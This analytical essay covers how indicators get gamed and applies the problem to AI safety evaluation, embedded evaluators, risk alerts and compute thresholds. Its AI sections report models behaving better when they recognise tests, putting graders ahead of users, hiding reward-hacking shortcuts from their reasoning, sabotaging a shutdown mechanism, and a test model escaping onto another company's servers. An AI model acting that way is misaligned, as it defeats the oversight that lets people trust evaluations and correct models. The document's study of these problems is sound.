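Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in 20% of attempts, and in only 5% three months later. The developer may have strengthened the safeguards, or it may have gamed the indicator by training the model to refuse the testers' particular phrases. The testers may also have miscounted, which a recount would reveal. To tell real improvement from gaming, testers can try new attacks of the same difficulty. If these succeed 5% of the time, the safeguards are stronger, but if they still succeed 20% of the time, the developer has only trained the model to refuse the original phrases.

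An indicator can be gamed without anyone being dishonest. Officials can persuade themselves that a generous way of counting is fair, and training can lead a model to exploit a test even though nobody wanted it to. One sign of gaming is that the errors all favour whoever controls the number, since ordinary mistakes should go both ways.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for changing it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

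The regressional variant comes from luck. If a publisher tests 50 models and calls the top scorer the safest, that model is probably both safe and lucky, and will tend to score lower in a second test.

In the extremal variant, a measure works in the usual range but fails at the extremes. A model that refuses a larger share of dangerous requests is generally safer, but one that refuses every request would get a perfect score and drive its users to less careful competitors.

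The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when people try to improve an outcome by changing a measure that does not cause it. For example, companies with long safety policies may have fewer accidents because they also have large safety teams. If so, making another company write a longer policy would not reduce its accidents, because it would not enlarge its safety team.

The adversarial variant involves someone with different aims, such as a company that obtains a tester's questions and trains its model on the answers.

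Only the adversarial variant necessarily involves gaming. The other three can mislead the public even if everyone is honest, so catching cheats is not enough. They also need different fixes. A second test corrects for luck, for example, but doesn't fix a measure that fails at the extremes.

### Britain's 100,000 tests

On 2 April 2020, when Britain was doing about 10,000 COVID-19 tests a day, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 a day by the end of the month. On 1 May he announced that the country had reached 122,347. The total included 27,497 kits posted to homes and 12,872 sent to other testing sites. Many of these kits were still unused, and some would never be used. Without the kits, the total was 81,978.

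Nearly two thirds of the reported increase was therefore real, and the target probably helped cause it. But the way officials counted tests also distorted other statistics. If 5,000 tests had come back positive that day, they would have made up 6.1% of the tests carried out but only 4.1% of the published total, making the epidemic look milder.

David Norgrove, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to Hancock in June that the aim seemed to be to show "the largest possible number of tests, even at the expense of understanding". Hancock had staked his reputation on the target, so he had the most to gain. He could meet it this way because it did not specify when a test counted, and his own department set the target, counted the tests and announced the result. The target also had to be met on only one day, and the daily total fell below 100,000 again soon afterwards. A target for the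 number of results returned to patients over a month would have been much harder to game.

### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments wanted a high rank because it could attract investors. The bank suspended the report in 2020 after staff raised concerns about the data. The law firm WilmerHale published the findings of an inquiry in September 2021.

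WilmerHale found that World Bank staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition of the bank's ranking under pressure from its leadership. China was 85th in the draft and 78th in the published ranking. At the time, the bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. In the 2020 edition, changes to the data made Saudi Arabia the most improved country instead of Jordan. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the bank's leaders in 2017, denied pressuring staff. She had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, which kept her after its own review. The World Bank ended the ranking on the day the findings came out.

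China and Saudi Arabia gained prestige, and the bank could hope for goodwill from important members. This was possible because the managers who could order changes also depended on the countries they ranked, and because many countries had nearly equal scores. An increase of less than one point out of 100 moved China up seven places. The gaps in the AI Safety Index are similarly narrow. Only 0.01 points separate Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so changing a single grade could reverse their order.

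Governments could also climb the ranking without anyone altering the data. India rose from 142nd to 63rd between the 2015 and 2020 editions. The bank measured only Delhi and Mumbai, so the rise was weak evidence about the rest of India, though businesses in those two cities may well have benefited from the reforms.

### How companies can raise their scores

Chatbot Arena is a website that rates AI models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

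Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, and chance moved each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated version would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers showed that chance matters by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart. In practice the versions differ in quality, so the top version's lead is partly real. The Arena could remove most of the luck by discarding the votes a company used to choose a version and rating that version again with new votes.

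Large companies also received far more data on what the site's users liked. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 30%. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on such data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But there were good grounds for concern, because a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation came second on the leaderboard, while the publicly downloadable version later came 32nd.

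The Arena measures popularity, not danger, but a company could game a safety index the same way by submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the safest version's result. The people running the index would then need to check that customers get the version they tested.

A model can also get a high score because its training material included the test questions. This often happens by accident, since developers train models on much of the internet. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing about 1,000 new problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests the benchmark may have exaggerated their ability, but the strongest models did about equally well on both sets.

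Selective disclosure is the easiest way to game an indicator, because every published figure can be true. Suppose a company's scores on 20 safety tests are spread evenly from 50 to 88, with an average of 69. If it publishes only the ten highest, the average is 79. A company can also choose its wording. For example, Anthropic said its research speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, but Brinsa reports that its private estimate was just below 2.

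### Publishers and governments

Publishers need attention, funding and access to the companies they rate, so they also have reasons to prefer certain results. An alarming result attracts more press coverage, while a mild one may keep a company willing to share information or pay for the next assessment. Publishers can act on these preferences without falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to include or where to put the boundary between two grades. They can reduce suspicion of bias by setting these rules before they see the results.

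A government can change an indicator by redefining what it counts. Suppose a country records 400 AI incidents in a year, of which 250 are near misses. If ministers decide to count only incidents that caused harm, the total falls to 150, and they can announce a drop of more than 60%. Ministers who wanted support for a strict new law could instead broaden the definition to raise the total. There may be good reasons for either definition, so the fairest rule is to let an independent statistics office choose.

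### Models that recognise tests

Unlike countries and schools, AI models may themselves recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that this ability, called evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of tests that judge models by their behaviour.

The clearest evidence comes from a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the study found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

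Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will observe misbehaviour in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of cases. If the next version has the same two rates of misbehaviour but recognises 95% of tests, they will observe it in 1.45% of cases. The published rate would fall by almost half, although the model behaved no better in real use.

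Models can also learn to satisfy the grader, which in reinforcement learning is often a program or another model that decides which results earn a reward. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI in which models, as this training went on, increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions and even the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders.

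*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may be a real improvement, since developers have worked hard on the problem. But the same result could appear if models had become better at recognising evaluations, or if their cheating had become harder to detect. A random sample of real sessions would help separate these explanations, because those sessions contain no test to recognise.

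### Google's accidental penalty

Developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, which works only if the reasoning continues to reveal it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacking" (taking shortcuts to get a reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

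During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, that number rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it openly discussed fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have reported a large improvement, even though it was taking more shortcuts and hiding more of them.

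Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was not based on the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the other one. Training reinforced reasoning that avoided the penalty, and leaving out certain words was one way to avoid it, so the fall could happen without the model intending to deceive. The run was small and was not part of a model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

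Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy is sensible, but the penalty in this run was an accident, so a publisher who relies on models' reasoning should ask developers whether any part of training could have affected that reasoning. Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning reveals. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when the model came out because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not yet exist.

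### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) argues that Goodhart's law is a worse problem for AI than for schools or businesses. Before a school can teach to a test, its teachers have to understand the test and change their lessons. In AI, according to the essay, benchmarks feed directly into the reward that a model learns to maximise, so the model adapts without human involvement. The essay also argues that an AI model will not ignore obvious ways to improve a score, as people stubbornly do. It concludes that governments should rely less on measurement and more on learning and inquiry.

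Google's result supports part of this argument, because the reasoning adapted to the penalty although nobody at the company wanted it to. But the essay also claims that models learn from an evaluation while it is running, which is not how most evaluations work. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed during a test. The result changes the model only if its developer later trains on it or uses it to choose between versions. Adaptation to a test therefore depends on people's decisions, and they can decide to keep the test out of training. They have less control over evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a kind of test it has never taken.

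The contrast with humans is also too strong. In less than a month, British officials found a way of counting that met Hancock's target.

Gaming is a much more serious problem for safety tests than for capability tests. A model cannot fake the solution to a hard problem it has never seen, so a high score on new problems shows real ability. But a capable model can give bad answers on purpose, and a model that would misbehave in real use can behave well in a test. High capability scores are therefore more trustworthy than low ones, and bad safety results are more trustworthy than good ones. The public can still learn a lot from these tests if it gives less weight to reassuring results.

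Inquiry is open to gaming too. A company can prepare its staff for interviews and choose which documents investigators see. Comparing nine companies is also difficult when different people investigate each one. Inquiry would work better as a check on scores than as a replacement for them.

### Secret questions and changing measures

The usual defence against training on test material is to keep some questions secret. Suppose a publisher writes 1,200 questions, keeps a random 200 secret and publishes the rest. A model answers 90% of the public questions correctly and 78% of the secret ones. The 12-point gap (95% interval about 6 to 18) is a good estimate of how much the model benefited from seeing the public questions or others like them.

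Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they are sensible. The questions also do not stay secret for long if the publisher has to send them to a model running on its developer's computers. Secrecy does little to prevent evaluation awareness, because a model may still recognise a test from its style.

Changing the measures in an index makes it less worthwhile to prepare for them. Suppose a company can raise its score on any ten tests from 50 to 90 by preparing for them. If an index always uses the same ten tests, the company's score rises to 90. If the publisher instead draws ten at random from a list of 40, the company's expected score is only 60, because on average it has prepared for a quarter of them. However, the score may then change from one year to the next because the tests changed. Keeping a few tests fixed and reporting them separately would preserve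 the trend, though companies would soon prepare for those.

### Missing data and audits

An index needs a rule for companies that withhold results, and a poorly chosen rule rewards them for withholding. Suppose three companies have safety scores of 80, 60 and 40, and the publisher fills any gap with the average of the published scores. If the company with 40 withholds its result, it gets 70 and ranks above the company with 60. If the publisher instead gives zero for a missing result, the company scores higher by disclosing its 40.

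Scoring a missing test result as zero can be unfair to a small company that could not afford the test, and readers could take the zero as a sign of danger. It also encourages companies to run a cheap, easy test to fill the gap. An indicator's publisher can limit these problems by setting minimum standards for a test, offering to run it for small companies, and marking every zero that stands for missing data.

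Auditors can catch manipulation that no scoring rule would prevent. For a ranking like *Doing Business*, a permanent record of every change to the data, including who made it and why, would let an auditor easily compare the draft with the published version. Deterrence is harder because it requires large penalties when most manipulation goes undetected. If a flattering number is worth $10 million to a company and auditors catch one manipulation in ten, the penalty must exceed $100 million to make manipulation unprofitable. California caps fines for violating a safety framework at $1 million per violation.

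Even without fines, an outside review can improve what a company publishes. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and judged that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Such a review can correct a poor argument, but it relies on the company for evidence.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

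In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for six people from METR. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators will instead examine the unpublished information and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

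OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, instead set out narrower pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

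| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A few models, selected internal tests and past records |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information, by narrow redactions | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
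| Further limits on publication | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence for anything learned from staff | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

All three evaluators can disclose that redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

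Redaction could make a report misleading even if the company has a good reason for every deletion. Suppose evaluators have ten pieces of evidence, five worrying and five reassuring. The worrying ones may reveal more about how the company makes its models capable, which is what competitors most want to know. If the company removes four worrying pieces and one reassuring piece, readers see one worrying piece and four reassuring ones. Evaluators could correct this impression by reporting how many of the redacted pieces were worrying and how many were reassuring.

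METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It also notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. Redactions were less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report noted. That report was about the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, and research speed is probably more commercially sensitive, so the difference doesn't show that companies have become more secretive.

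Some critics doubt that such evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority. The concern about staff is fair. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. But despite depending on Anthropic, METR published the unwelcome finding that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold.

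Evaluators can also have financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He says Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

Access to staff is the main dispute at OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. That rule may well deter employees from raising complaints about the company. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to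 speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Limits on evaluators' access affect how much a favourable report should reassure the public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. If evaluators with full access would find it 80% of the time, their finding nothing would lower that chance to about 5%. If evaluators with narrow access would find it only 30% of the time, their finding nothing would lower it only to about 15%.

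Nobody knows what share of problems evaluators find, but companies could help estimate it by planting problems for them to find, much as GovAI proposes for testing a company's own monitoring. Looking for the planted problems would take some of the few weeks that evaluators have inside the company.

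## How the public and governments respond to a published risk level

An accurate risk level makes people safer only if somebody acts on it. An experiment from the first months of COVID-19 found that a more alarming level made people less careful, although publishers tend to assume it will make them more careful.

### When a higher risk discourages precautions

In an online survey of 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, Akesson and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned participants to see experts' highest estimate of how infectious the COVID-19 virus was, their lowest estimate, or neither. Participants tended to greatly overestimate infectiousness, and seeing the experts' estimates partly corrected this. The more infectious they believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from other people.

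Akesson and colleagues called this the fatalism effect. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* defines fatalism as the belief that one's actions have little or no effect on important outcomes. This belief can follow from arithmetic. Suppose a person expects to meet ten infected people, and a precaution would cut that to five.

| Chance of infection at each meeting | Risk without the precaution | Risk with the precaution | Reduction |
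|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 23% | 17 points |
| 13% | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

Staying at home becomes more worthwhile as the virus becomes more infectious, but only up to a point. Someone who believes the last row has little selfish reason to do it. If the second row is correct, that person is giving up a large benefit because they overestimate how infectious the virus is.

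The experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did, and was run when the virus was new. By contrast, Dryhurst and colleagues (2020) surveyed ten countries and found that in each, people who perceived a greater risk from COVID-19 reported taking more precautions. Both results could be true, because a person can be very worried about a disease and still think precautions work. The survey also found only a correlation, whereas Akesson and colleagues changed people's beliefs at random.

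According to *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, people in Switzerland who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more fatalistic, but there was no such link in Israel. The same article describes an American experiment by Hayes and Clerk in which a text arguing that the pandemic was unstoppable made people more fatalistic, while one about how effective people's efforts were made them less so. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* found that more fatalistic participants were less inclined to support measures against the virus.

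Publishers of AI risk indicators should state what could lower the risk next to the risk itself. "A 10% chance of catastrophe, or 4% if governments require outside testing" gives people a reason to support outside testing, which the 10% figure alone does not. The 4% would be even harder to estimate than the 10%, so a publisher should include it only if forecasters have considered how testing would change the risk.

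### The American terrorism alert

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a terrorism alert system with five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level never fell to green or blue. It rose to orange five times by the end of 2003 and returned to yellow each time. From January 2004 until the government abolished the system in 2011, it stayed at yellow, although some industries and cities had higher levels for a time. The government used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

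When a national risk level stays the same for seven years, people can learn almost nothing from it about whether this month is more dangerous than last month. Officials had little reason to lower the level from yellow to blue, because people would have blamed them if an attack had followed, and they faced no penalty for leaving it alone.

The alert also gave ordinary people little to do. Federal agencies had protective measures for each level, but officials mostly told the public to be vigilant and carry on as normal. During the orange alert of February 2003, they gave more specific advice, suggesting that people keep duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against a chemical attack. Hardware shops sold out of these supplies, and comedians mocked the advice for weeks.

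Robb Willer (2004) compared 26 terrorism warnings reported in the press with 131 Gallup polls taken between February 2001 and May 2004 to test whether warnings raised President George W. Bush's approval rating. On average, the rating rose by 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, which is hard to explain as a judgement of his performance against terrorism.

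A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so nobody could have detected such an effect after a single warning. The finding depends on averaging many warnings during an unusual period that included the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. It also doesn't show that the government issued warnings to gain popularity. But Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in a 2009 memoir that colleagues had pressed for a higher level days before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether they were motivated by security or politics. The level did not change, and others involved denied any political motive. The public could not judge who was right because the government had published no criteria that would have settled whether the evidence justified orange.

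The system that replaced the colours in 2011 corrected several of these faults. It had two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent", and each alert was to describe the threat, recommend actions and expire on a stated date unless officials renewed it. But the new system had the opposite problem, as the government had not issued a single alert by December 2015. It then added a lower category, the bulletin, for threats too general to qualify for an alert.

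### False alarms and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after receiving many that turned out not to matter. Hospital software, for example, warns doctors about possible drug interactions many times a day. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Overriding an alert is often the right decision, since many do not apply to the patient, but a doctor who dismisses alerts by habit will sometimes dismiss an important one.

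Evidence from tornadoes is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different records and found that where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that people's estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate where they lived. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. If people haven't noticed the false-alarm rate, it can't make them complacent, so the higher death toll may have another cause. People may also misreport what they do in a storm.

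If false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings, a more sensitive alarm can protect fewer people. Suppose a strict rule triggers warnings for 70% of disasters, and 75% of people respond because false alarms are rare. It protects about 53% of those in danger. A looser rule triggers warnings for 90% of disasters but causes so many false alarms that only half the public responds, so it protects 45%.

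False alarms cost money. The US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities spent about $70 million a week on extra security during the orange alert of March and April 2003. At that rate, the 30-day alert cost them about $300 million.

People may mistake a reasonable warning about an AI catastrophe for a false alarm. If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, that won't make AIRO's forecast of 0.47% wrong, but some people will remember only that experts worried and nothing happened. A successful precaution has the same effect, because it prevents the disaster that would have justified the warning. Publishers can reduce this problem by explaining in advance what they expect at each risk level, including how often they expect nothing to happen.

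### What warnings about AI do to opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about the harm that AI already does, such as spreading false information or discriminating against job applicants. Their three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, tested some critics' argument that warnings of human extinction distract people from these immediate harms. Other participants read headlines about the immediate harms or about AI's benefits. In all groups, people worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

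This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. But a few headlines in a survey influence people much less than months of news coverage do. Parliaments and newspapers also have limited time and space, so a committee could spend a year on extinction and neglect discrimination even if its members cared about both.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive seem to have little effect on public attitudes. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang surveyed about 2,400 American adults in March 2024. Each participant read either no forecast or an expert forecast that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people slightly more anxious about losing jobs to automation but did not meaningfully change their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

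If a 34-year difference in an expert forecast of AI's arrival barely changes support for a policy, a two-minute move of a symbolic clock is unlikely to change it either. This comparison is limited because the forecast was about when AI would arrive rather than how dangerous it would be, and opinions may have changed since early 2024, when the technology was much weaker. Risk indicators may influence officials more than the public, since officials follow them more closely and can act without waiting for public opinion to change.

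### Levels that inform and levels that trigger action

A published risk level can simply inform, leaving the response to whoever hears it, or it can be tied to a rule that requires a government or company to do something specific when the level is reached. Germany tried both kinds during the pandemic.

In early March 2021, Germany's federal government and states agreed to bring back restrictions in any district where the weekly number of new COVID-19 cases stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. Several states then avoided or softened the restrictions when their districts passed the limit. In April the federal parliament wrote the limit into law. Above 100, districts had a night-time curfew and limits on private meetings, whether or not local politicians agreed, and above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person.

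The law made the response predictable, but it relied on recorded cases, so a district that tested fewer people could have stayed under the limit. The case count also became much less informative within months, because the same number of cases led to far fewer hospital admissions as older people got vaccinated. The law's automatic restrictions expired at the end of June, and in September parliament made hospital admissions the main measure instead.

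AI companies also set triggers for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how most of these policies define dangerous capabilities and compare them with test results. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires stronger safeguards for a model that crosses a "Capability Threshold". Such a policy is more like the agreement between the German states than the later law, because the company that has to act can also change the rule.

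A trigger can also require an explanation rather than a particular action. If British inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the government explaining why and what the bank will do about it. The bank remains free to set interest rates as it sees fit. Similarly, an AI company whose model reached a published level could be required to explain within 30 days what new safeguards it had introduced or why it thought none were necessary.

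### Six warning levels for loss of control

So far, the Institute for Security and Technology's scale for loss of control is only informational. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues base it on a method intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. The method separates behaviours that would be worrying in theory from documented cases of them. They look for seven behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing goals that only resemble the intended ones, and drifting away from safe behaviour.

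| Level | Colour and name | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | No worrying behaviour, even in research |
| 1 | Green, low | Worrying behaviour only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Isolated incidents in products, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3 | Orange, high | Consistent patterns across products, or two or more of the behaviours together |
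| 4 | Red, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Black, emergency | Controls no longer work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

These descriptions are much more specific than "elevated" or "18 minutes to midnight", and people can use them to argue about a particular case. They would still disagree about some cases, such as the escape of OpenAI's test model in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the model, which suggests Level 1. The model also broke into another company's servers, which could make this an isolated incident outside the laboratory, or Level 2. It did measurable harm, which is one of the signs of Level 4. Because "and/or" joins some of the criteria, it is unclear how many a case has to meet.

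The levels also don't reflect how often a behaviour occurs in tests. In one experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 trials. The finding would count towards Level 1 even if the model had done so only once. A published level would also not show the improvement in follow-up tests, where clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

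Like the American terrorism alert, the scale may never return to its lowest steps, because its criteria let old incidents count indefinitely. Counting only incidents from the past 12 months would allow the level to fall, which would make a rise more informative.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want the levels to help companies and governments agree on responses before a crisis, but the levels describe conditions and don't assign duties. The researchers planned to set out practical safeguards in later publications. Agreeing on duties early matters because there could be little time to act. The researchers warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act too quickly for people to contain it. A government that waited for a red level to decide how to respond would probably be too late. Participants in two crises simulated by the institute also had large gaps in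 their knowledge of what losing control of AI could involve, so some preparation has to happen before any level is announced.

### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an American proposal that names no author or sponsor, would set hazard levels for AI models and require safeguards at each level. NIST, the government's standards institute, would define the levels with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them, with the required safeguards, within six months.

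The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check that the safeguards match the hazard. METR's staff have a similar role at Anthropic, but the company agreed to have them there. The examiners could look only at national security, not at what models say about politics or at ordinary business decisions. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks from AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability.

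A hazard is the harm that something could do, while risk also depends on the safeguards around it. A laboratory at biosafety level 4 handles some of the deadliest viruses known, yet its neighbours may be safe because its staff work in sealed suits or cabinets. A high level on a hazard scale for AI would therefore be an instruction to the developer rather than a signal for the public to be more or less alarmed, which would avoid much of the problem of alert fatigue. Each level would apply to one model, so a single dangerous model would not raise the level for every company.

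The proposal takes biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories as its examples. Nuclear categories depend largely on the amount and type of radioactive material at a site, which inspectors can measure. An AI model's hazard has to be inferred from tests, and the model may recognise the tests and behave differently. The hazard can also rise after release when users give the model better tools. Biosafety levels are a closer comparison, because experts assign them by judging how a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. But germs change more slowly than AI models, and six months is a short time to define levels that would remain useful for years.

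### How a compute threshold ages

Lawmakers have often avoided these difficulties by using the number of calculations it takes to train a model, which is easier to measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) proposed safety levels based partly on thresholds for this number. At 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need a national authority to approve its safety plan in advance, and authorities would also have to accept an assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below a set limit. The next level began at 10²⁷ operations and covered systems that might lead to artificial general intelligence.

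Training compute has advantages as a trigger for legal duties. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so the duties can begin before a dangerous model exists. It is also objective, and a high threshold exempts small companies and universities that can't afford large training runs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in many American bills to an executive order by President Biden, which used 10²⁶ operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.

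In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some more capable than any earlier model, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations meant to catch the most advanced models would therefore miss several of them. Better training methods can reduce the number of operations a model needs, so Anthropic may not have been trying to stay below the threshold.

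Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the third year, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Training compute became a poorer guide to danger for other reasons too. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or give a model more computing time to answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. Lowering the threshold every year would compensate for the average improvement in methods, but would also gradually cover harmless models from smaller developers.

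The EU has a partial remedy. According to CSIS, the EU can directly designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, and its threshold is lower than those in American laws. California's remedy is slower because its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature then has to adopt them. A threshold with an expiry date would put more pressure on lawmakers, who would have to renew or replace it.

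### Binding triggers or discretion

A binding trigger is predictable. A company can see in advance what it will have to do if it builds a larger model, and a government can't quietly ignore the risk level when the company is a national champion or an election is near. Rivals also need this predictability to accept a joint slowdown, since each wants to know that the others will have to stop at the same point.

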